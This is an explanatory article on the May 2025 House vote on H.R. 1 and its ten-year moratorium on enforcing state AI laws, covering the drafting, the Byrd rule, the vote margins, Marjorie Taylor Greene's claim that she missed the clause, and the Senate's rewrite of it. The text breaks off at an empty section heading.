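# The House's 215-214 vote of May 22, 2025 for the budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

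## What was the state AI moratorium, and why was it in a budget bill?

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R. 1), a large tax and spending bill, by 215 votes to 214. Section 43201 contained the AI moratorium, a clause that would have barred states and localities from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Some members who had voted for the bill later said they had not known of the clause or that they opposed it. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

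### Reconciliation, the Byrd rule and preemption

Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Budget reconciliation lets a simple majority pass bills that change spending, revenue or the debt limit, according to Ballotpedia's *Budget reconciliation process in U.S. Congress*. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025, so they could use reconciliation to enact President Trump's program without Democratic votes. The process starts with a budget resolution, in which Congress tells committees how much to save or spend. Each committee drafts changes to the laws in its own field, and the Budget Committee combines the drafts into one bill. Medicaid, radio spectrum and AI ended up in the same bill partly because the House Energy and Commerce Committee oversees all three. That committee's target was $880 billion in savings over ten years, according to *Policy analysis* by Zweifel-Keegan,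 who runs the Washington office of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The Byrd rule limits what a majority can include in such a bill. Senators may object to a provision that is extraneous to the budget, and if the objection is upheld, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. A provision can fail because it has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or because its budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other policy. According to Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, used the rule even against the bill's title, arguing that a name has no direct bearing on the budget. The rule applies only in the Senate, so the House can pass a provision that is unlikely to survive there.

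Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress usually does this by writing a national rule that replaces the state rules. The AI moratorium was unusual because it would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without putting any federal rules in their place. Zweifel-Keegan therefore treated it as a fallback, short of ordinary preemption, for a Congress that had not agreed on national AI rules. He also thought that, if it passed, there would almost certainly be lawsuits over whether Congress may stop states from enforcing their own laws.

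### From the committee draft to the House text

The idea dates from May 2024, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" moratorium. In early May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was unsure what the term meant but liked the sound of a single, light federal approach, and the others agreed (Hendrix 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). Days later, on May 11, Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the chairman of House Energy and Commerce, released his committee's draft, which included the moratorium. Zweifel-Keegan took the timing as a sign that the two chambers had been coordinating.

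The committee began its markup, in which members debate and amend a draft, on May 13 and debated the clause early the next morning. Democrats opposed it. Kathy Castor of Florida called it a "shocking surprise addition" and read out letters against it from groups including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media. An amendment to remove the clause failed, and the committee approved its part of the bill 30-24.

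On May 18 the Budget Committee voted 17 to 16, with 4 members voting present, to send the assembled bill to the House, according to the roll call in the U.S. House of Representatives' *On Favorably Reporting the One Big Beautiful Bill Act to the House* (2025). The reported bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* (2025), has the same moratorium wording as the May 11 draft. The wording changed at the Rules Committee stage, when the terms of floor debate are set. The committee worked from a new print of the whole bill, which the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 1* (2025) describes as the Budget Committee's text "with modifications".

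Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to get a floor vote on removing the moratorium, but the Rules Committee refused on May 21 by 8 votes to 4, according to its report, *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R.1) to Provide for Reconciliation* (2025). The report also contains the manager's amendment, a package of late changes by the bill's leaders. One line of the amendment limited the ban to laws "of that State or a political subdivision thereof". Without those words, the ban might have applied to state officials enforcing federal statutes.

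### Why the clause sat beside $500 million

Section 43201 of *H.R. 1*, as passed by the House, first gives the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old business systems with commercial AI, adopt AI models in its work and strengthen cybersecurity. The moratorium comes next, in subsection (c).

Zweifel-Keegan thought the placement was deliberate and reconstructed the argument it was meant to support. The Commerce Department is to buy commercial AI, and conflicting state laws slow its spread, so pausing those laws would help the department spend its money well. That would give the pause a budgetary purpose and an answer to a Byrd rule objection. He noted that none of this was explicit in the text and that critics would find it contrived. Hendrix reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the clause's main defender at the markup, made a similar argument there.

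This argument is weak, because nothing in the section made the money depend on the ban. The Commerce Department could have spent all $500 million with every state law in force. The ban also covered many AI systems the department would never buy, such as companion chatbots for teenagers or a private landlord's tenant-screening software. The Senate's drafters later looked for a stronger link between the ban and federal money.

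### What the passed text covered

The wording of May 11, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), differs from the passed text in several places.

| | Committee draft, May 11 | Text the House passed, May 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws covered | Any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | A state's or locality's own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" them |
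| Link to commerce | None | Only AI "entered into interstate commerce" |
| Criminal law | No exemption | Exempt, to the extent that a violation carries a criminal penalty |
| "AI system" | Any data system, software, hardware, application, tool or utility that uses AI | The same list without "software" and "application" |
| Commerce money lasts until | September 30, 2035 | September 30, 2034 |

The criminal exemption was the most important of these changes. A spokesperson for Energy and Commerce told the IAPP that the revisions followed talks with consumer protection groups and were important for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material. The other edits had less effect. "Otherwise regulating" is a catch-all, so the two verbs before it hardly narrow the moratorium. The bill did not define "entered into interstate commerce", and almost any AI product on general sale would seem to qualify.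 The phrase may have excluded a system that a state agency builds for its own use.

The bill defined its terms broadly. It took its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. An "artificial intelligence model" was a software component that applied AI technology and used computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn defined inputs into outputs. An "artificial intelligence system" had to use AI only "in part". An "automated decision system" was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issued a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". That last definition covers statistical credit scores, whether or not they are considered AI.

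The ban fell on enforcement alone. Legislatures could have gone on passing AI laws, and existing ones would have stayed on the books, unenforceable until the ten years ran out. The exceptions were these:

- laws whose primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline licensing, permitting, routing, zoning, procurement or reporting so that people can adopt it more easily;
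- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes, fees or anything else), unless the requirement comes from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems in the same way;
- laws that impose no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems;
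- any provision of a law, to the extent that violating it carries a criminal penalty.

How these provisions fit together is unclear. The conditions on purpose, requirements and fees are joined by "and", while the criminal exemption follows an "or". Read literally, a state law without criminal penalties was exempt only if it met all of those conditions, so it had to exist mainly to promote AI. No ordinary consumer protection or civil rights statute does, so the allowance for generally applicable laws would have almost no effect. But if meeting any one condition were enough, a law that charged no fee would be exempt however heavily it regulated AI.

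The drafters presumably intended a middle reading, in which a law survives if it either promotes AI or treats AI no worse than other technology. Zweifel-Keegan read the committee draft, which had the same "and", as sparing technology-neutral laws. Obernolte told a House hearing on May 21 that states could still use consumer protection laws that do not target AI specifically. A court would probably have agreed with them, but a company facing a state lawsuit would have had good reason to argue for the literal reading.

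### Three state laws under the passed text

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, was then due to take effect in February 2026. It covers "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Their developers and users must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and must assess the systems' impact and notify the people affected. The state attorney general enforces these duties through civil penalties. The moratorium would clearly have blocked the law's enforcement, because the law singles out AI, imposes documentation and other duties on it, and carries no criminal penalty. Zweifel-Keegan named it as the kind of law the clause targeted. On Obernolte's reading, Colorado could still have applied its general discrimination laws to an employer whose software rejected applicants by race.

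Tennessee's ELVIS Act is a harder case. It protects a person's voice, including a simulation of it, against unauthorized use. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cited it on May 21 as a protection her state needed and the moratorium put at risk. She may have been only partly right. The rule against copying a voice applies to human impersonators and ordinary audio software as much as to AI models, so it looks like a generally applicable law. But the act also creates liability for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission, and a developer could argue that this is in practice a rule about AI. Tennessee law also makes unauthorized commercial use of a voice both a misdemeanor and grounds for a lawsuit, so prosecutors could have relied on the moratorium's criminal exemption. It is unclear whether that exemption, given its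 words "to the extent that", would also have covered a singer's civil suit, or whether a private suit counts as enforcement by a "State" at all.

Under the text the House passed, states could still have prosecuted people under laws that make it a crime to create or share a sexual deepfake. The committee draft did not clearly protect such a law if it was written specifically about AI-generated images. Even under the passed text, the moratorium could have blocked provisions of the same law that let victims sue for damages or required AI companies to build in safeguards, if those provisions carried no criminal penalty.

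The exemption also didn't list which crimes qualified, so a legislature could have tried to keep its AI rules in force by attaching a small criminal fine to each one.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters first pointed to the number of AI bills before state legislatures, which exceeded 1,000 in 2025. Thierer had already counted over 700, including federal bills, in his 2024 proposal. Most bills die, so these totals overstate how much law a company has to obey, but a firm that sells one product nationwide has to keep track of all of them. Thierer testified at the May 21 House hearing that "costly, contradictory regulation" would crush small innovators and that a moratorium would give them breathing space, according to Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. Obernolte also presented the clause as helping small companies more than large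 ones.

Competition with other countries, especially China, was the other main theme. R Street told the Energy and Commerce Committee that a learning period could help the United States win the race for global leadership in AI. Cruz titled his hearing "Winning the AI Race". Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately, and he asked for a "time out" while the federal government worked out a policy.

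Cruz's favorite precedent was the internet tax moratorium of 1998, which he described as a ten-year measure. Zweifel-Keegan puts its initial term at three years and doubts the parallel, because a tax on online sales is plainly a matter of interstate commerce, while rules on how people develop and use AI are less closely tied to it.

Opponents objected that nothing would replace the state laws. Blackburn said that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed preemptive protections of its own. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, predicted a "decade-long regulatory vacuum", since Congress had repeatedly failed to regulate social media and privacy. Thierer replied that general laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products would still apply to AI, and that the pause covered only new state laws. He was probably right about the general laws, but the moratorium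 would also have suspended AI laws that states had already passed.

The consumer protection argument against the moratorium was that general laws address some harms late or not at all. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, testified beside Thierer on May 21. Members had brought up a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot. Kak argued that similar products were multiplying and that such harms should be prevented. A lawsuit under general law, like the one over the boy's death, comes only after the harm. GovTech reported that Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, called the moratorium "a giant gift to Big Tech".

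Both Republicans and Democrats raised the states' rights objection. Dozens of state legislators and attorneys general, including Republicans, opposed the clause, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri joined Blackburn, a fellow Republican, in opposing it.

At the markup, Obernolte said that no one believed AI should go unregulated and that "no one wants this to go on for ten years". He blamed the delay in federal legislation on state legislatures, which he said were attached to their own frameworks, had resisted a federal privacy law in 2024 and would do the same on AI. But the clause set no deadline for Congress and had no provision for ending the moratorium early, so it would last the full ten years if Congress did nothing. Polis, who had signed Colorado's law, supported a moratorium but wanted it to last two to four years.

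## How did the bill pass by one vote, and what were members voting on?

When the House Rules Committee met on H.R. 1 at 1 a.m. on Wednesday, May 21, Republican leaders did not have the votes to pass it. Andy Harris of Maryland, who chairs the conservative Republican House Freedom Caucus, said there was "no way it passes today" (Caldwell, 2025, *House Passes 'Big, Beautiful' Budget Bill*). The caucus wanted deeper changes to Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, and a faster end to clean-energy subsidies. Republicans from high-tax states wanted a larger federal deduction for state and local taxes, and had turned down Speaker Mike Johnson's offer to raise the cap from $10,000 to $30,000.

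President Trump went to the Capitol on Tuesday to urge House Republicans to finish negotiating. On Wednesday his budget office warned that failure to pass the bill would be "the ultimate betrayal". That afternoon, Trump and House leaders met Freedom Caucus members at the White House.

More than 100 Democrats came to the Rules Committee to argue for changes, according to Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat. In the evening, about 19 hours into the session, Republican leaders released the manager's amendment. After 21 hours, the committee voted 8 to 4 along party lines to send the bill to the floor (Lord and Wilson, 2025).

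The amendment contained the concessions the holdouts had bargained for. It raised the deduction cap to $40,000, moved the start of Medicaid work requirements from 2029 to December 2026, and ended some clean-energy tax credits sooner. It also gave states $12 billion for border security costs and renamed the bill's "MAGA" savings accounts for children "Trump" accounts. The House Rules Committee's *House Report 119-113* (2025) summarized all this in one sentence as "technical and conforming changes" to clarify references and satisfy Senate procedure. The one-line edit to the AI moratorium was in the same list.

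### From 11:50 p.m. to 6:55 a.m.

The House began debating the rule, House Resolution 436, at 11:50 p.m., according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. McGovern first raised two procedural objections, one about earmarks and one about costs the bill imposed on states. Each led to a short debate and a vote, and Republicans won both. The main debate on the rule started just after 1 a.m., and the House adopted the rule soon after 2:30.

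Members then voted on an unrelated air pollution measure before turning to the bill, for which the rule allowed two hours of debate. A Democratic motion to recommit, which would have sent the bill back to committee, failed. The House passed the bill at 6:55 a.m., according to Brad Johnson's *House GOP Pass H.R. 1, The One Big Brutal Bill Act* (2025). The party totals below come from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025).

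| Question | Roll call | Result | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take up the rule despite the earmark objection | 139 | 217-211 | 217 yes | 211 no |
| Take up the rule despite the objection about state costs | 140 | 216-211 | 216 yes | 211 no |
| End debate on the rule | 141 | 213-211 | 213 yes | 211 no |
| Adopt the rule | 142 | 217-212 | 217 yes, 1 no | 211 no |
| Send the bill back to committee | 144 | 212-216 | 216 no | 212 yes |
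| Pass the bill | 145 | 215-214 | 215 yes, 2 no, 1 present | 212 no |

### What the closed rule meant for the AI clause

H.R. 1 came to the floor under a closed rule, so no member could offer an amendment there. When the House adopted the rule, it automatically adopted the Rules Committee's version of the bill, as changed by the manager's amendment. Members never voted on that amendment separately.

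The rule also waived all procedural objections to the bill, including any based on the requirement that a committee's report be public for 72 hours before the House takes up the bill. Members had only a few hours to read the manager's amendment before they voted on the rule, although the AI moratorium had been in published drafts since May 11.

Luz Rivas proposed an amendment to strike the moratorium, and Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon co-sponsored it. It was number 215 on the House's published list of amendments, which ran to at least number 485. Democrats on the Rules Committee forced votes on whether to allow 29 of these amendments, including Rivas's. One Republican, Chip Roy of Texas, did not vote on hers.

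The eight Republican votes against allowing her amendment are poor evidence of what those members thought about state AI laws. The committee rejected all 29 requests, and no Republican voted for any of them, including those on insulin prices, gun silencers and food aid for veterans. The Republicans were protecting a closed rule, though some may also have supported the moratorium.

Democrats had one more chance to change the rule, but they did not use it to try to remove the AI moratorium. McGovern asked the House to vote against ending debate on the rule so that he could propose allowing a single amendment, from the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to remove the cuts to health care and food assistance. That amendment would have deleted subtitle D of the Energy and Commerce title, which covered health, along with provisions elsewhere in the bill. It would have left the moratorium, which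 was in subtitle C.

The House held no separate floor roll call on the AI clause. A Republican who disliked the clause but wanted the tax cuts could ask leaders to change the text before the House took up the rule setting the terms of debate. After that, the member could vote against the rule, vote against the whole bill, vote present or stay away.

### What the two parties said the bill was about

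Erin Houchin of Indiana, who managed the rule for the Republicans, began by saying that the bill would make the 2017 tax cuts permanent and spare the average taxpayer a 22 percent tax increase. She then discussed energy production, deportations, 700 miles of border wall, Medicaid work requirements, student loans, nearly $150 billion for the military, and tax relief on tips and overtime. Other Republicans repeated parts of this list. Troy Downing of Montana said that a vote against the rule or the bill was "a vote to raise taxes on every single American."

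Budget Committee chairman Jodey Arrington of Texas described the bill in similar terms after it passed. In the House Budget Committee's *Chairman Arrington Celebrates House Passage of One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), he named border security and defense, tax cuts, energy and lower spending, but did not mention AI.

Democrats described the same bill as a transfer from the poor to the rich. McGovern called it a "tax scam" that would take health care and food from families to pay for tax breaks for billionaires. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York said 13.7 million people would lose health coverage, a figure that Houchin disputed. Jahana Hayes of Connecticut said the bill would cut SNAP, the federal food assistance program, by about $313 billion. Others attacked it for adding to the debt, cutting off funding for Planned Parenthood and loosening rules on gun silencers.

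McGovern used the objection about costs to states to talk about food aid rather than state powers. The bill would make states pay for part of SNAP benefits for the first time. Houchin conceded that the bill imposed a number of mandates on states and defended them as a way to give states "skin in the game".

News coverage had the same emphasis. ABC News's *Republican-led House passes Trump agenda bill by a single vote* (Peller, Pecorin and Jones, 2025) described the bill as a package of tax cuts, Medicaid reform and immigration spending. Brad Johnson, a critic of the bill, highlighted its tax cuts, repeal of climate programs, faster approval for oil and coal projects, and $100 million for the White House budget office to cut regulations.

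Ocasio-Cortez called it a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one loaded with unrelated provisions. Speaking about Planned Parenthood and health coverage, she told Republicans that they would wake up in the morning and realize what they had voted for.

### The five Republicans who did not vote yes

Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio voted against the bill, and both objected to its effect on the deficit. Massie spoke during the debate on the rule, in time McGovern gave him. He called the bill "a debt bomb ticking" and said it would raise borrowing now in return for promises of restraint five years later, which no future Congress would have to keep. He said the bill's authors expected $20 trillion of new debt over ten years, and he thought the figure would be closer to $30 trillion. He also said, "If something is beautiful, you don't do it after midnight," a complaint about the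 hour.

Davidson had announced his position early on Wednesday, according to Caldwell. He wrote that he loved many things in the bill, but that "deficits do matter and this bill grows them now." He still voted for the rule, as did Harris, but Massie did not.

Harris voted present. The Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn’t vote for Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’* (2025) quotes him as saying afterward that he did so "to move the bill along in the process for the president". He also said there was more to do on the deficit and on waste in Medicaid. None of the three men mentioned AI in these statements, and Harris's earlier demands had been about Medicaid and energy subsidies.

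If Harris had voted no instead of present, the count would have been 215-215, and a tie defeats a bill in the House. Four other conservatives had also voted present in the Budget Committee, which let them withhold their approval without stopping the bill. Roy, Ralph Norman, Andrew Clyde and Josh Brecheen helped block it there on Friday, May 16, then voted present on Sunday so that it could advance 17-16, as ENR's *House Republicans Advance 'One Big Beautiful Bill' With Narrow Support* reported. If any one of them had voted no again, the committee would have tied.

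The other two Republicans, Andrew Garbarino of New York and David Schweikert of Arizona, missed the vote. Speaker Johnson said that Garbarino "fell asleep in the back" and that Schweikert was too late with his voting card. Johnson told reporters that both would have voted yes and that the total was "really 217".

### Could one objection have stopped the bill?

The House has 435 seats, but only 432 members were in office that morning. Three Democrats had died since the start of March: Sylvester Turner of Texas, Raúl Grijalva of Arizona and Gerry Connolly of Virginia, who died on May 21, the day the debate began. If all three had voted no and every other vote had stayed the same, the bill would have failed 215-217.

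With 432 members, the margin was as thin as it could be. The table shows what other choices would have done.

| Change from the actual vote | Count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 215-214 | Passes |
| One yes becomes a no | 214-215 | Fails |
| One yes becomes present, or that member is absent | 214-214 | Fails |
| Harris votes no | 215-215 | Fails |
| Garbarino and Schweikert vote yes | 217-214 | Passes |
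| Garbarino and Schweikert vote yes, and one yes becomes a no | 216-215 | Passes |
| Garbarino and Schweikert vote yes, and two yeses become noes | 215-216 | Fails |

Any one of the 215 Republicans who voted yes could have defeated the bill by voting no. One of them was Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who later said she had not known about the AI clause.

If one Republican had refused to support the bill because of the moratorium, other members might well have voted differently too. No record shows what Republican leaders would have done, so what follows is inference. Two likely supporters, Schweikert and Garbarino, had missed the vote, and Garbarino was apparently asleep in the building. House leaders can keep a vote open beyond its minimum time, and if they had been one vote short, they would surely have sent someone to wake him. With both men's votes, the bill could have survived one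 Republican switching to no. Leaders could also have asked Harris, who said he wanted the bill to move along, to vote yes.

Two or more firm objectors would have been harder to outvote, so leaders would have had to persuade them or make concessions. Leaders had readily made concessions in the manager's amendment, rewriting the tax deduction, the Medicaid deadline and the energy credits within a day to win votes. They could have deleted the AI clause in the same amendment, or promised the objectors that the Senate would remove it.

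On Wednesday afternoon, removing the clause would have taken one more line in the manager's amendment. After the House adopted the rule, the text was fixed, and a change would probably have required another Rules Committee meeting and another floor vote. A member who found the clause at 6 a.m. could still have caused a delay, but Johnson wanted to pass the bill before the Memorial Day recess and would have had good reason to settle quickly.

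The leaders would also probably have lost few votes, if any, by dropping the moratorium. None of the holdouts' demands that Caldwell reported concerned AI, and the moratorium had little to do with the taxes and spending that most Republicans talked about.

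## Who later said they had missed or opposed the clause, and could they have known?

On June 3, 2025, twelve days after she voted for the bill, Marjorie Taylor Greene wrote on X that she "did not know about this section on pages 278-279". In the same post, which Fox News printed in full, she said she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to the AI moratorium and would have voted no if she had known it was there. She called on the Senate to remove it and promised to vote against the bill if it came back to the House with the clause in it.

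The same day, a NewsNation host asked Greene how she could have missed the clause. She answered that members do not get the full text "until very close to the time to vote for it", and that she had not seen the two pages containing the clause, according to The Daily Beast's *Marjorie Taylor Greene Scrambles to Explain Voting for Trump’s Bill*.

On June 5 she presided over a House Oversight Committee hearing on AI in the federal government. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that she said at the hearing she had thought she was "voting on taxes, energy, and border security". Erin Houchin had opened the debate on the rule with the same three subjects, in the same order.

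### Greene's two objections

Greene made two separate arguments in her post. One was the states' rights argument that Congress should be "reducing federal power and preserving state power". She told Fox News on June 4 that the bill "destroys federalism" for ten years and that this would be unacceptable whichever party was in charge. This argument does not depend on AI. Applied consistently, it would also rule out a one-year pause or a strict national AI law that replaced the state ones.

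Her other argument was that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years, so it is dangerous to stop states from regulating it for that long. A shorter pause would partly meet this objection, as would federal safety rules that applied during the pause. Expert witnesses at the June 5 hearing generally agreed that a patchwork of state laws could limit innovation, but said they could not predict what rules the technology would need in a decade.

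At the hearing, Greene applied both arguments to jobs. Her district depends heavily on manufacturing, and she said AI could raise its unemployment rate from 2.8 percent to one of the highest in the country, according to FOX 13's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*. She said people would go hungry if Georgia could not make laws to protect jobs. The moratorium would probably have blocked a state law limiting employers' use of AI to replace workers, but it would not have stopped Georgia from paying for retraining or raising unemployment benefits.

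She also warned that the government would take private land to build AI infrastructure, but nothing in the clause authorized that.

### Other Republicans' views

MeriTalk wrote that "several Republican members of the House and Senate" were having second thoughts about the bill because of the moratorium. The only House member it named was Greene, who said she had missed the clause. The opponents it named in the Senate, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, had not yet voted on the bill. The report does not show whether the unnamed members had missed the clause, disliked it all along or turned against it after the vote.

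Clay Higgins of Louisiana, another Republican who had voted yes, defended the clause at her hearing. He said that states would remain free to debate, pass and enact AI laws, and that the federal government was only requesting a pause in enforcement. He was right that legislatures could have kept passing laws, which Greene's post had denied. But the text made the pause mandatory, since under it no state "may enforce" such laws for ten years.

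Republican senators who supported the moratorium were unmoved by Greene's post. Ted Cruz called the moratorium "a terrific policy" and told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that he was not too concerned about her opposition. Mike Rounds of South Dakota addressed the states' rights argument, saying he liked local control but that it was unworkable for AI and the country needed a national policy. That is a reasonable case for a national law, but the House clause did not contain one. Bernie Moreno of Ohio said Republicans could introduce the clause as a separate bill if it failed under the Senate's rules.

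### What members could have known

The clause had been public for eleven days when the House voted. A member or an aide had at least these chances to learn of it:

| Date | Event | Time before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 11 | Energy and Commerce publishes its draft | 11 days |
| May 14 | The committee debates removing the clause | 8 days |
| May 16 | The Associated Press runs a story about it | 6 days |
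| May 21, soon after 10 a.m. | Suzanne Bonamici objects to it in a House speech | 21 hours |
| May 21 | Witnesses argue about it at a House subcommittee hearing | The day before |
| May 21 | The Rules Committee refuses to allow a floor vote on removing it | The day before |
| May 22, about 3:45 a.m. | Brendan Boyle objects to it in the debate on the bill | 3 hours |

The Associated Press story *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that the clause had surprised people who follow the technology industry and "outraged state governments". Anyone who saw the headline knew roughly what the clause did.

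Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, spoke first when the House met on May 21. She spent most of her five minutes on health care, food aid, student loans and energy, but near the end she said that "tucked into this bill" was a "10-year block" on state regulation of AI (Congressional Record, 2025). She said this might make sense if there were federal rules on safety, security and bias, but there were none. Tom Emmer of Minnesota, the House Republican whip, spoke next and paid tribute to a retiring member of his staff. Few members usually attend these morning speeches, so her speech is better evidence that Democrats had raised the issue than that Greene had heard it.

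Boyle of Pennsylvania, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, managed his party's time for the first hour of debate on the bill. According to the Congressional Record (2025), at 3:45 a.m. he called out "just one deeply troubling provision hidden in this bill", the block on state AI regulation. The next Republican to speak, Jodey Arrington, talked about work requirements for food stamps. None of the Republicans who spoke in the remaining 25 minutes of the Budget Committee's time answered Boyle on AI. Andrew Clyde of Georgia did answer the Democrats' complaints about gun silencers, saying that he had asked for that provision.

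Greene may well have missed Boyle's speech too. The House held no roll call between 2:49 a.m. and the motion to send the bill back to committee, shortly before passage, so members did not need to be in the chamber.

### Why the clause was easy to miss

The bill ran to 1,038 pages, and the moratorium took up two of them. The table of contents listed section 43201 as "Artificial intelligence and information technology modernization initiative", which described part of the section but gave no hint of a ban on enforcing state AI laws. Four health sections had "moratorium" in their titles, so an aide who scanned the contents for that word would have found pauses on Medicaid enrollment rules and nursing home staffing standards, but not the one on state AI laws.

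Greene was right that the final text came late. Republican leaders released the manager's amendment about eleven hours before the House passed the bill. Reading all 1,038 pages of the bill at two minutes a page would take almost 35 hours.

But that doesn't explain why she missed this clause, which the manager's amendment barely changed. Greene did not sit on any of the three committees that had handled it, so she did not vote on it in committee. Her staff could still have found it by searching any of the drafts for "artificial intelligence". The Daily Beast noted that members often lack time to read long bills, but their staff normally check them for problems.

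She would not have learned of the clause from the debate on the rule. According to the Congressional Record, no speaker mentioned AI, even when members argued about what the bill would impose on states. That argument was about food aid and Medicaid, and Houchin defended the bill's new requirements for states as "good things that reduce the size and scope of Federal Government". A member who relied on Houchin's speech would not have expected the bill to suspend state laws.

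Jim McGovern, who led the Democrats' side of that debate, attacked several provisions by page number, citing pages 247, 559, 600 and 1,024 but not the two pages on AI.

Even Boyle spoke of "provisions that we are discovering" in the bill, although his committee had voted on a version containing the moratorium four days earlier. His remark may have been partly rhetorical, but it gives some support to Greene's complaint about the process. Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, told the House that he had read both the bill and the manager's amendment. He sat on Energy and Commerce, where the clause began, so he had an earlier chance to see it than most members.

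This evidence makes it believable that Greene did not know about the clause. It also shows that she could have known, since her office had more than a week to find it.

### "Read the bill"

Democrats ridiculed Greene's post. Eric Swalwell of California told her, with an expletive, that her one job was to read the bill. Ted Lieu, also of California, said the AI clause was one reason he had voted no, and added that it helps to read things before voting on them. Mark Pocan of Wisconsin told her, "You own that vote," according to the Washington Examiner (2025). The conservative commentator Dana Loesch also said Greene should have read the bill.

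Greene told Fox News that a representative should be humble enough to admit a mistake, and that the clause mattered far more than her having missed it. She also said she should have been able to trust fellow Republicans not to destroy federalism. Online, she said she would take criticism from "the perfect people that have never made any mistakes", and argued that no lawmaker can read every detail of a bill that size.

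Members of Congress normally do rely on trust, as Greene said, because they cannot study every provision. They depend on committees, party leaders and their own staff. But the committee had published the clause, and Jay Obernolte had defended it openly at the markup. If Greene relied on her colleagues to tell her about anything she might oppose, they either didn't think of her objection or didn't agree with it.

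She also accused the Democrats who had voted against the bill of overlooking the clause. "NONE of them said a single word about this clause until I went public," she wrote, and asked whether any of them had really read the bill. Her claim was false. At least four of the Democrats who voted no had already opposed the clause. Bonamici and Boyle objected on the House floor before the vote, Kathy Castor attacked it in committee, and Luz Rivas proposed an amendment to strike it.

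### Would she have voted no?

Her claim that she would have voted against the bill is harder to test than her claim that she had not known about the clause. She told critics on June 3 that she disliked the bill's cost but had wanted to pass it as a "critical step" toward the agenda voters had chosen in November. She had already accepted one thing she disliked to get the rest. Voting no would also have meant defying Trump when her party needed her vote to pass the bill.

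Still, she had little to gain by inventing the story. It made her look careless and brought mockery from both sides. It also put her at odds with a president she usually supported, although she stressed her loyalty to him. And she made a specific promise about her next vote, which everyone could check.

Greene never had to act on her promise to vote against the bill if it still contained the moratorium. The Senate removed the clause on July 1, and on July 3 she voted for the bill, which passed the House 218-214. Her vote was consistent with her promise, but it does not show whether she would have held out against Trump and her party's leaders if the clause had survived.

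Her later conduct is somewhat better evidence that she meant it. In November 2025, when Trump and Republican leaders in Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, she again said that states must keep the right to regulate AI. She had by then fallen out with Trump over other matters, so she risked less by opposing him than she would have in May. But her argument was the same as in June, and this time she made it before any vote.

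## How did the Senate remove the clause, and did that settle the matter?

On June 5, two weeks after the House vote, Ted Cruz released the Senate Commerce Committee's part of the budget bill, with a rewritten AI moratorium. The House clause ordered every state to stop enforcing its AI laws. Cruz's version instead added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states federal grants for internet access. A state had to pause its AI regulations to qualify, according to Roll Call (2025).

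Cruz was trying to satisfy the Byrd rule. Inside Global Tech (2025), a law firm's blog, concluded that the House's blanket ban would probably have broken it. But the rule allows a provision that is a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending, and a promise not to enforce AI laws could count as a condition of a grant. The House bill had placed its ban next to $500 million for the Commerce Department without making the ban a condition of that money.

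### What the parliamentarian decided

The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises senators on whether a provision breaks the Byrd rule. She cleared Cruz's text in a ruling announced on June 21, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025). The text's small budget items apparently helped it pass her review. Axios (2025) reported that it set aside $25 million for AI infrastructure contracts, and that the Congressional Budget Office had found a small budgetary effect in parts of the section.

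A few days later, the Senate parliamentarian reopened her review because senators disagreed about how much broadband money the condition covered. Cruz released a revised text on June 25 that presented the pause as voluntary. On June 27, Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian had found the provision compliant "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz declared the issue "settled".

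### Were existing broadband grants at risk?

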